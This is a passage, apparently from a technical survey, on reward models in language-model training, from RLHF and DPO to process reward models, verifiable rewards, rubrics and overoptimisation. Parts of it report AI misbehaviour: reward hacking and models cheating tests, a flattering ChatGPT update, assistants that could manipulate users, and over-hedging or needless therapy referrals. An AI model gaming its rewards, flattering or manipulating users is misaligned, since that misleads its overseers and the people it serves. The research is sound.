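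Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time over those of the equally large GPT-3, or 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to get it to follow instructions. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text supplied, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. Part of the improvement came from training the model to imitate the labellers' answers, which already produced a better assistant than GPT-3. Reinforcement learning with the reward model improved it further.

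The labelling instructions also affected the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues had told labellers to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and they suspect that this made InstructGPT hedge on easy questions. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Labellers prioritised helpfulness when they produced the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. InstructGPT usually followed harmful instructions, as its training had encouraged.

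### Anthropic's weekly comparisons

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with 52-billion-parameter models and choose between two replies at each turn. In some conversations, the workers asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In others, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, which the researchers counted as the worse one.

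The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They selected workers for the quality of their writing, not for agreement with the researchers, and later found that the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time. Workers rarely checked facts, and often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. The reward model had a similar weakness. In one test, where a user asked how US presidential elections work, it scored a polished explanation with errors much higher than a reply that admitted ignorance. However, people had written both replies, and the model had been trained only on machine-written text.

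As in the Atari experiments, people kept comparing the latest policy's output. Anthropic added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained a new reward model and policy roughly once a week for about five weeks.

To check that the benefit did not come just from having more data, Bai and colleagues trained two assistants on equal numbers of comparisons, one using only comparisons from the start of the project and the other using an even mixture of early and later ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mixture. The comparisons also became harder to predict as the replies improved. The final reward model correctly predicted 74% of the earliest comparisons but only 67% of the newest.

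The researchers noticed that, for much of training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point:

gain in reward ≈ constant × √KL

Doubling the reward gain thus takes four times the divergence. Suppose a model has two possible replies, which score 1 and 0, and starts by writing each half the time. If training raises the share of the better reply to 55%, the average reward rises by 0.05 and the KL is 0.005. At 60%, the reward has risen by 0.10 and the KL is 0.020. For a small change in the policy, the reward changes in proportion to that change, but the KL grows with the square of that change because it is at its minimum when the policy hasn't moved.

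Bai and colleagues suggested using this relation to predict how far a policy must move to reach a given reward. This reward is the reward model's score, which may not match people's opinions. To check this, they trained two reward models on separate halves of the comparisons and used only one to train a policy. The two models' scores for the policy agreed at first, but later the model used in training gave higher scores than the other. The KL penalty did little to prevent this, since it usually lowered a reply's score by less than 0.1, and the researchers thought it might be unnecessary.

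Bai and colleagues also found that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. A reward model trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. A model trained on a mixture learned both, but some early assistants told users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this behavior to their own instructions, which had workers always pick the more harmful reply. As a result, the conversations kept getting worse, and the data contained few examples of a thoughtful refusal.

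### Comparisons made by a model

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, stopped asking people which replies were more harmful and asked a language model instead. Their method has four steps:

1. An assistant answers a provocative prompt, criticises its own answer in light of a written principle, and revises it. Another model learns to imitate the revised answers.
2. This second model writes two replies to each prompt.
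3. A *feedback model* reads the conversation, both replies and one of 16 principles. It gives the probability that each reply is the better one.
4. A reward model learns from 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then works as before.

One principle asks which reply a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

The reward model learns from the feedback model's probabilities as well as its choices. If the feedback model gives one reply a 70% probability of being better, the loss is lowest when that reply scores log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85 higher than the other. If the label recorded only which reply won, training would keep pushing the scores apart. A similar problem arose when the feedback model wrote out its reasoning first, because its probabilities then came close to 0 or 100%. The researchers limited them to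 between 40% and 60%, which corresponds to a score gap of at most 0.41. Without the limit, the assistant learned to give more extreme replies.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than the assistant trained entirely on human comparisons. But new instructions told them to prefer replies that explain an objection over replies that avoid the question, whereas workers had tended to reward evasion in the older human comparisons. The result therefore shows that model-made comparisons can work, but not that a model judges harm better than people with the same instructions.

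Constitutional AI still uses a reward model and changes only where some of its labels come from. Its 16 principles are easier to inspect than 100,000 comparisons, whose combined effect nobody can take in. Researchers can also change the assistant's aims without collecting new human labels. For example, when training went on too long, the assistant became too harsh or told users who had asked harmful questions that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. They acknowledge that they chose the principles ad hoc, and each principle's effect depends on how the feedback model interprets it.

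### Llama 2's two reward models

Anthropic had trained one reward model for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Meta trained a separate model for each, as *Llama 2* (2023) describes, because the two aims sometimes conflict and a single model may not learn both well. A model that scores safety also has to detect prompts that seek something harmful.

Both reward models started from versions of the chat model. Otherwise, a reward model might lack knowledge that the chat model has and end up favouring invented facts. Meta collected more than a million comparisons in weekly batches and asked people how much better the preferred answer was. It used their replies to add a margin m to the loss:

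loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m )

The margin is larger when the preference is stronger. If the chosen answer already scores 2 more than the rejected one, the loss is 0.13 without a margin and 0.31 with a margin of 1, so training keeps widening the gap.

The table shows how often each model agreed with people's choices on its own subject:

| Strength of preference | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
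|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |
| All comparisons | 64.5% | 63.2% |

Most of the errors that make the overall figures look poor are on pairs that people also found hard to separate. The results give uneven support for having two models. The safety model got only 56.2% of the helpfulness comparisons right, while the helpfulness model got 62.8% of the safety comparisons right, almost as many as the safety model did.

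Training still needed one number per answer, so Meta used the safety score for prompts tagged as risky and for any answer with a safety score below 0.15, and the helpfulness score for everything else. An unsafe answer therefore could not make up for its low safety score by being very helpful, as it could under a weighted sum.

### The reward inside the policy

Reinforcement learning with a reward model takes a lot of computation, because developers have to train several large models and keep generating new text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to train the policy directly on the comparisons. This method, DPO, starts from the usual objective, the average reward minus the KL penalty.

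*Step 1: express the reward through the best policy.* As before, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp( r / β ) and rescales them:

π\*(y | x) = ρ(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where ρ is the reference model, β the size of the KL penalty and Z(x) whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[ π\*(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

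If we subtract the penalty β log[ π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ] for a policy π from the reward, ρ cancels and the average over π's answers becomes β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. The policy can't change Z(x), and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*.

The second step removes Z(x), which would require a sum over every possible text to compute. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, and Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so Z(x) cancels.

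*Step 3: train the policy as if it were the reward model.* Put the policy in training in place of π\*, and define its *implicit reward* as

r̂(x, y) = β log[ π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ]

The loss is then the ordinary reward-model loss with r̂ as the score:

loss = −log σ( r̂(x, chosen answer) − r̂(x, rejected answer) )

An answer has a high implicit reward if the policy is more likely to write it than the reference model is. In the earlier example, the reference model writes a sensible reply 99% of the time and a strange one 1% of the time. If labellers mistakenly prefer the strange reply in 88% of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry formula implies a score difference of 2. With β = 1, DPO fits these preferences best when the policy writes the strange reply about 7% of the time. The implicit rewards are then log(0.069 / 0.01) = 1.94 and log(0.931 / 0.99) = −0.06, which differ by 2. Reinforcement learning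 with scores of 3 and 1 led to the same policy, so the labellers' mistake has the same effect with either method.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes direct preference optimization (DPO) as eliminating the need for explicit reward modelling. The reward remains implicit, and anyone with both the policy and the reference model can compute it for any answer. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that this form doesn't limit the choices a reward can predict or the best policy it can have. Two rewards that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt predict the same choices and have the same best policy, and every such family of rewards includes one that DPO can represent.

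The two methods have the same optimal policy in theory but can produce different policies in practice. A separate reward model can score new answers that the policy generates during training, even on prompts that no labeller has seen. Standard DPO trains only on the recorded pairs. Its loss also depends only on the relative probability of the two answers in a pair, so training can make both less likely and shift probability to answers that nobody has compared.

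Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human references about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for reinforcement learning with a reward model. People comparing the two methods directly preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. In a task that rewarded positive film reviews, DPO obtained more reward at each level of KL divergence than reinforcement learning, even when reinforcement learning used the true reward. DPO's advantage in that case must have come from easier optimisation, not from a better estimate of the reward. The evidence on dialogue is weaker because the only model in that comparison trained with reinforcement learning did no better than its base model.

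Separate reward models remained in use after DPO was introduced. When Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024, it used a reward model to pick the best of several sampled answers for Llama 3 to imitate, and DPO to train it on comparisons between answers.

### One score for many people

All these methods turn many people's choices into one score. Lambert and colleagues argue that this confuses three concepts. In control engineering, a *cost* is a measurable quantity, such as energy use, that an engineer wants to reduce. A *reward*, a term from research on animal learning, is a signal that steers behaviour towards a clear goal. A *preference* is one person's judgement between options, and can depend on how the screen displays them. A labeller's standards may also shift during a long session, but training treats each choice as independent evidence about one fixed function.

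They also object that developers presume one model can represent many people. Economists disagree about whether preferences can be added up at all, and Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Training also gives a choice about healthcare the same weight as a choice about food. Held-out comparisons are unlikely to reveal such conflicts, just as they are unlikely to reveal the judges' shared mistakes.

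The rate at which labellers agree does not show whether they disagree by mistake or because their preferences differ. Two labellers picked at random would agree on 73% of pairs, as OpenAI's did, if 84% of people favoured the same answer in every pair and the rest made mistakes. They would also agree that often if everyone agreed on 46% of the pairs and people split evenly on the others. In the first case, a single score can be right for nearly everyone, but in the second it goes against the preferences of half the people on more than half of the pairs. OpenAI usually had only one contractor label each comparison, so its training data could not show which case applied.

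In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed that the standard method settles such disagreements by ranking answers by how often they win against all the alternatives, a voting rule known as the Borda count. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others. But if every pair appears equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, so the reward model puts B first. B may well be a fair compromise, but nobody decided that it should win, and A would come first if the developers left C out.

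Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. The range is narrow for an answer that everyone finds mediocre and wide for one that divides people. They tested this on Anthropic's comparisons without marking which ones concerned helpfulness and which harmlessness. When they judged answers by the low end of the range, the model less often ranked a harmful reply to a trick prompt above a safe one.

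Other researchers model different people's preferences separately. Sriyash Poddar and colleagues (2024) inferred a short numerical description of a user from a few of her choices and gave it to the reward model as an extra input. Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) proposed learning a separate reward for each group of people with similar preferences, then training the policy to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. Skalse and Abate proved that no single reward can express this kind of worst-case rule.

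With these methods, a developer can model disagreement instead of averaging it away, but still has to decide how to weigh one group against another and which preferences an assistant should refuse to serve. Ouyang and colleagues had suggested adapting models to different groups, but noted that a model adapted to one group can still affect people outside it.

### Preference models in 2025 and 2026

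Developers now describe preference models as one source of reward among several. According to its 2025 account, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model using programs to check answers in mathematics and coding, and reward models for general requests. The reward model for helpfulness learned from 66,000 pairs of responses that another language model had compared. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final reinforcement-learning stage, because it found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

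Alibaba's 2025 report on its Qwen3 models describes a similar division. A reward model trained on human preferences scores answers to requests that have no reference answer. When OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of ChatGPT the same year, it explained that its rewards cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its written guidelines and liked by users. The faulty update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

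In January 2026, Anthropic published a new, much longer constitution for its assistant, Claude. The company said that Claude itself uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses.

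## Program checks, step scores and written criteria as rewards, 2021 to 2026

People who compare two solutions to an arithmetic problem may prefer the better-explained one even if its answer is wrong. A program can avoid this mistake by comparing each answer with the known one. In 2021, researchers began training reward models on the results of such checks. By 2025, some developers had dropped the reward model for these tasks and used the check's result as the reward.

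### Verifiers trained on final answers

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, collected 8,500 school-level problems, known as GSM8K, that each take two to eight steps of simple arithmetic. GPT-3 models trained to imitate written solutions often made one mistake and never recovered. By a rough extrapolation, a model trained this way would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3. The researchers therefore trained a *verifier*, a reward model that predicts whether a solution is correct:

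1. A language model, the generator, learns from the written solutions. It goes through them only twice, because its own solutions become too alike if it continues.
2. The generator writes 100 solutions to each training problem.
3. A program labels each solution 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The verifier learns to predict these labels.

Given a new problem, the generator writes 100 solutions and the system returns the one that the verifier scores highest.

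The verifier makes a prediction after every token, and the target is always the label of the finished solution. Cobbe's group minimised the squared error of these predictions. Lambert gives the cross-entropy loss that later became standard:

loss = −(1/T) × sum over tokens of [ z log pₜ + (1 − z) log(1 − pₜ) ]

Here T is the number of tokens, z is the label, and pₜ is the predicted probability of a correct answer after token t. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, this loss does not require pairs of answers.

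Suppose the generator reaches the right answer from a certain half-finished solution 30% of the time. The verifier's loss is lowest if it predicts 0.3 at that point. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, this prediction is the generator's value function at that point, and only the prediction after the last token estimates the reward itself. Verifiers trained to predict only at the end soon overfitted, and those trained to predict at every token ended up better.

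With a verifier, a 6-billion-parameter generator slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without one. But the verifier didn't help when there were few training problems, and it could give wrong solutions high scores. Results improved as the generator wrote more solutions per problem, up to 400, and then declined. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain one of these highly scored wrong solutions. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did better than the reverse, and suspected that verifiers often rely on rough signs of quality instead of checking the work.

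### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A solution can contain a mistake and still end in the right answer. One problem in GSM8K asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model trained by DeepMind correctly answered 12, but its explanation included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day". The program labels this solution 1, for correct, because it checks only the final answer.

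*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of training a verifier. An *outcome reward model* learns from the final answer, as in Cobbe's work. A *process reward model* learns from people's judgements of the steps. Annotators marked the first major mistake in a solution, meaning a false statement or a step the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the mistake received the label 1, and the mistaken step and all later steps received 0. If a four-step solution goes wrong at step three but ends in the right answer, its step labels are 1, 1, 0, 0, while its outcome labels are all 1.

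The loss has the same form as before, with one term per step:

loss = − sum over steps of [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

where yᵢ is the label of step i and pᵢ the predicted probability that the solution is sound so far. The annotators supplied 9,856 such labels for 1,560 solutions.

In the table, each system generated 96 solutions per problem and chose among them by majority vote or with a reward model. The last column covers only solutions with a correct final answer. The models trained by reinforcement learning had seen only five worked solutions beforehand.

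| Training | Choice among solutions | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
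| Reinforcement learning on the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

Training on final answers alone produced about as many right answers as imitation did and needed far less human writing, but more of those right answers rested on bad reasoning. The figures for reasoning are noisy because raters often disagreed, so the gap between 4.4% and 3.5% is weak evidence of a real difference.

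In the last two rows, a learned prediction of whether the answer is right was, surprisingly, a better reward than the exact check. This is probably because the outcome reward model had learned to judge steps. Its predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Recognising a bad step is probably easier for a network than working out the answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to a right answer. An assistant, by contrast, may well raise its users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them.

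Another argument for judging steps concerns safety. An assistant rewarded for users' satisfaction over time could earn more reward by changing what users want. If people instead judge each action when it happens, a later change in their wishes adds nothing to that action's reward. But the people judging must understand the actions. Anyone can measure a finished computer chip's power consumption, but only an expert can judge whether a particular component was well placed.

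### 800,000 judgements of single steps

With so few step labels, the process reward model had barely improved on the outcome reward model. OpenAI tried again with about eighty times as many labels and MATH, a harder set of competition problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative one. Neutral steps are valid but misleading or unhelpful. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions by a version of GPT-4.

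The researchers mostly showed annotators solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current process reward model. Such a solution must contain a mistake that the model failed to detect, so labeling it is sure to add useful training data. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions at random needed about 2.6 times as many labels to get the same result.

Researchers ranked whole solutions by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. Five steps at 0.98 each give 0.90, but replacing one of them with a step at 0.3 lowers the product to 0.28. The product also penalises length, since twenty steps at 0.98 give only 0.67.

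Lightman and colleagues found that their large process reward model, choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, picked a right answer for 78.2% of the test problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote. Because the two reward models had learned from different solutions, the researchers also trained small models on identical solutions with either step or outcome labels, using the large process reward model in place of human annotators. The models trained on step labels did better for every amount of data. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the large process reward model also did best, with 72.9% against 63.8% for the outcome reward model.

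Lightman and colleagues call this a negative alignment tax, because the method they consider safer also performed better. But they used the scores only to choose among solutions from a fixed generator, so their results don't show whether step scores remain reliable when a policy trains against them.

### Step labels without people

Human step labels are expensive, so later researchers estimated them by having a model finish the solution many times from each step. If six of eight continuations reach the right answer, the step scores 0.75. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes this method, which the Math-Shepherd project made popular. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reports 1.5 million step labels made this way from 12,000 problems, without human annotators.

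Unlike the human labels, these labels estimate a value, which depends on the model that finishes the solution. A false step that the model usually notices and repairs gets a high label, and a sound step towards a difficult proof gets a low one. Using such values as rewards also brings back the problem of the agent that waited next to the exit. Twenty steps worth 0.8 each add up to 16, while a correct four-step solution can get at most 4. Amrith Setlur and colleagues at Google (2024) instead rewarded how much each step *changed* the probability of success, measured with a separate model that finishes the solutions. If one fixed model makes all the estimates, these changes add up to the difference between the last estimate and the first, as in potential-based shaping, so padding a solution adds no reward.

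Learned step scores have proved unreliable. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that process reward models usually fail on problems harder than GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than language models prompted to criticise each step. *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using these models as the main reward, because policies can learn to exploit the models' errors. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing the learned judge with a program that checks whether each step returns the type of result it declares. Such a program can catch a step that returns a name instead of a date, but catching a wrong date would need a further check.

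### The check as the reward

In *Tulu 3* (2024), a team that included Lambert gave a name to the simplest alternative, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The objective is the familiar one, with a program v in place of the reward model:

maximise the average of v(x, y) − β × KL(policy, reference model)

A program can compute the reward by comparing a final number with the known answer, or by counting the paragraphs in a reply that should have exactly two. As the Tülu team acknowledges, this idea was already common elsewhere in reinforcement learning. Researchers had also trained translation models on BLEU, another score computed by a program, nine years before the Tülu work. Checking a final number measures what the user asked for, unlike BLEU, on which a good translation can score low.

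*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained from a base model that had only learned to predict text, without any worked solutions to imitate. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. A program judged accuracy by checking the final answer in mathematics and running tests in coding. The format reward required the model to mark off its reasoning from its answer.

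For each question, the model wrote 16 responses, and the algorithm compared each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and ignore the format reward. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the rewards for that question don't change the model.

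The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its responses also grew much longer, and it began to reconsider earlier steps, although no part of the reward was based on either.

DeepSeek used no outcome or process reward model here, citing its observation that "neural reward models are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning". It also said in the report that retraining such models to keep up with the policy takes a lot of computation and complicates training.

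Program checks still leave some need for judgement. R1-Zero's reasoning mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, although this slightly lowered performance. Competition websites keep their code tests private, so DeepSeek had an earlier language model write tests for 7,655 problems. It kept only tests that correct programs passed and that caught incorrect ones. A solution that passes these tests may still not do everything the problem requires.

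*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists other areas where a program can check the answer, including formal proofs, games and factual questions checked against a database. It says that the only remaining way for these rewards to fail is for the model to find solutions that pass the check without being correct. That exception is large, and some models do cheat the tests they are given.

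### Rewards from the world

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton made the broader case for such rewards in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They object to what they call human prejudgement, as when a labeller decides which of two cake recipes looks better without baking either. An agent trained on such judgements cannot find a strategy that works well but the labeller underrates, so human opinion limits how good the agent can become.

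Silver and Sutton propose using a *grounded* reward instead, which measures the consequences of an action. People can still supply it, for example by reporting how a cake tasted. For other tasks, it might come from exam results, sales, energy use or a person's heart rate. They point to AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for formal mathematics, which started from about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by trying them out in a program that checks proofs.

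An obvious objection is that most tasks have no such reward. The consequences of career advice, for example, arrive years later and depend on many other things. *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't discuss the essay, but it names writing as a task for which a reliable reward is hard to build. For such tasks, DeepSeek relied on supervised examples and kept reinforcement learning short.

Even when many measurements are available, someone has to decide which of them to reward. The points in CoastRunners were a reliable measurement of the wrong thing. Silver and Sutton propose a neural network that would combine measurements according to the user's goal, so that "improve my fitness" might lead to a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps walked. Feedback about the user's satisfaction would correct the network over time. Such a network is itself a reward model, because it turns data into a reward and learns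 from human feedback. Having better evidence to work from is a real improvement, but the network would still have to estimate what the user wants.

### Judges that write before they score

For tasks without a checkable answer, developers went back to learned rewards, but in a new form called a *generative reward model*. This is a language model that writes an assessment of an answer before scoring it, whereas the usual reward model outputs a score immediately. Writing the assessment lets the model use reasoning that can't be done in a single pass through the network.

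DeepSeek used its own V3 language model to compare answers for R1's helpfulness reward model. V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference and made sure the preferred answers were not longer overall.

Zijun Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University (2025) went further in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. Their judge works in three steps:

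1. It reads the request and the answers, and writes principles for judging this particular request.
2. It criticises each answer in the light of those principles.
3. It gives each answer a whole number of points.

The judge was also trained by reinforcement learning. It received a reward when it gave the highest score to the answer marked best in the training data, and a penalty otherwise. This reward is verifiable because a program can compare the judge's ranking with the recorded one. But the recorded rankings often reflect human preferences, so the judge can still learn people's mistakes.

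Such a judge can also improve its scores by using more computation. It can assess the same answers 32 times, writing different principles each time, and the sum of its scores makes finer distinctions than any single score. On four sets of test comparisons, 32 assessments raised the judge's average result from 69.9 to 71.0, or to 72.8 when a second model filtered out poor assessments. These gains are small for 32 times as many assessments, and training a policy requires a very large number of scores.

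*PRO-Step* (2026) applies a judge of this kind to single steps in systems that search for documents while they reason. A step can be logical but unsupported by the documents, so the judge has to assess both logic and support. *BioPRM* (2026) applies step scores to biology laboratory protocols, and its model gives the type of error as well as a verdict.

### Scoring an answer with a checklist

A judge that invents its own principles may overlook what matters most. A *rubric* is a list of criteria written in advance for one request. Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at the company Scale AI (2025) used such lists for training in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Language models wrote the criteria, mostly with the help of a reference answer, and sorted them into four groups with different weights. Another model then judged whether a response met each criterion, and the reward was

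reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

Suppose a parent writes that her daughter has just swallowed a button battery. A rubric for this request, with the weights from *Rubrics as Rewards*, might look as follows:

| Criterion | Group | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to go to an emergency department at once | Essential | 1.0 | yes | no |
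| Warns her not to make the child vomit | Important | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Suggests bringing the battery's packaging | Optional | 0.3 | no | yes |
| Avoids advice to wait for symptoms | Pitfall | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| Reward | | 2.9 in total | 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66 | 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66 |

Answer A is one sentence telling the parent to go to hospital. Answer B gives sensible advice about everything else but never mentions the hospital. Both earn the same reward, because in a weighted sum enough minor criteria can make up for a missed essential one. A designer could prevent this by giving no reward to any answer that misses an essential criterion, much as Meta let a low safety score overrule helpfulness in Llama 2.

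Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole checklist and asking for one overall score, which gave the best results in their first experiments. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, a model trained this way scored up to 28% higher, in relative terms, than one trained with a judge that had no checklist. But HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics and a language model, so the test resembles the training.

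A program check is a rubric with one criterion and no room for interpretation. Each further criterion brings back some of the difficulties of reward models, because a model has to decide whether an answer "explains the risk clearly", and nothing guarantees that the list is complete. But a doctor can read the table above and object to a criterion's weight, which she can't do with the parameters of a neural network.

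### Mixed rewards in 2026

Developers' reports from 2026 describe mixtures of these methods. For its model Kimi K2.5, the Chinese company Moonshot AI used program checks for reasoning and agentic tasks, and added a reward for staying within a token budget. Generative reward models scored responses to general requests, using several alternative rubrics so that the policy could not adapt to just one.

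Another Chinese developer, Zhipu, combined three sources of reward in training GLM-5 and explained what each was for. Rules are exact but cover only what someone can state as a rule. Reward models that output a number directly are fast and consistent but easier to exploit than generative reward models, whose scores vary more from one assessment to the next. Zhipu presumably kept all three because none is best in every respect.

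### Language models that play the environment

An agent that learns to shop on websites or answer customers needs somewhere to practise. Real websites are slow and hard to reset, a wrong click may place an order, and most sites give no signal that the task is done. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025), Zhaorun Chen and colleagues therefore had a language model play the website. Their system, DreamGym, works in a loop:

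1. The agent chooses an action, such as clicking on a filter in an online shop.
2. The *experience model* reads the task, the history and some similar steps from a memory of earlier interactions. It reasons about what would happen, then writes a description of the next page.
3. The experience model also supplies the reward, which is 1 if the agent has just completed the task and 0 otherwise.
4. The agent learns from these steps by ordinary reinforcement learning.
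5. A task generator writes variations of tasks that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

The fifth step matters because, as in DeepSeek's training, the model learns nothing from a group of equally good attempts. On WebArena, a set of imitation websites where reinforcement learning is hard to run, agents trained in DreamGym beat those trained with other methods by more than 30%. On two easier benchmarks, they roughly matched agents trained in the real environments.

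Yuetai Li and colleagues (2025) similarly had reasoning models simulate a customer-service agent's software tools without access to the real ones. In *Agent World Model* (2026), language models instead wrote the environments as code, each backed by a database. Running the code determines the next state, so an item in the agent's basket doesn't disappear because a model left it out.

Like Sutton's Dyna agents, an agent in DreamGym practices in a learned model that returns both a next state and a reward. Dyna's table contained only steps the agent had taken, so it could not predict what would happen in a corridor the agent had never entered. DreamGym instead uses a language model, whose training text covers many online shops and which can describe a page for any click. This makes the model useful from the start, but gaps in its knowledge are hard to detect because its description of a page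 that couldn't exist looks like any other.

An agent that trains only in a simulation, unlike Dyna, takes no real steps that could correct its model. If the experience model wrongly shows that an order has gone through, the agent learns to stop before paying. Chen and colleagues found that practice in DreamGym followed by a smaller amount of real interaction, a combination closer to Sutton's design, worked better than real interaction alone.

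The largest difference between Dyna and DreamGym is in the reward. Dyna's reward model was trained to predict measured rewards. In DreamGym, a task generator creates new tasks and the experience model determines whether the agent has completed them. No environment has ever supplied a reward for these tasks, so there is no measured reward to compare with the model's output.

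## How far a learned reward can be trusted under optimisation

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out comparisons between answers like those in its training data, often written by an earlier version of the policy. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy until it writes other kinds of answers, and the test gives little information about how accurately the reward model scores them. Researchers call this change in the answers *distribution shift*.

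Suppose one in a thousand of the starting policy's answers is bad, but the reward model scores it above every good answer. A test on 200 answers will probably contain no such answers, and a larger test will show an error rate of only 0.1%. If a system samples 16 answers to each prompt and returns the one with the highest score, it returns a bad answer to about 1.6% of prompts. With 1,000 samples per prompt, this rises to 63%, because most sets of 1,000 contain at least one bad answer.

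Best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, can return a given answer at most n times as often as the starting policy writes it. If the reward model's average error on the starting policy's answers is 0.01, its average error on the best of 16 is therefore at most 0.16. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and can turn an answer that the starting policy almost never wrote into the usual one.

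In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Lukas Fluri and colleagues studied how a reward model's test error relates to the performance of the final policy. They measured failure by regret, the amount by which a policy's true return falls short of the best possible. They proved that a low enough average error on the data guarantees low regret. But they also proved that for any fixed error level, however low, some realistic data distributions allow a reward model with that error to produce a policy with high regret.

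The two results are compatible because "low enough" depends on how rare the dangerous answers are. If a worthless answer makes up one part in a million of the data, overrating it by 1 adds only 0.000001 to the average error. A developer can rule out this mistake by getting the average below that figure, but most possible texts are far rarer than one in a million, so ruling out the same mistake for them requires a much lower average. The earlier bound on errors in predicted return doesn't have this problem because it applies only when the error is small everywhere.

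### A large reward model in place of people

To find out when true quality starts to fall, researchers need to judge quality at many stages of training, and human judgements are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a reward model instead of human judges.

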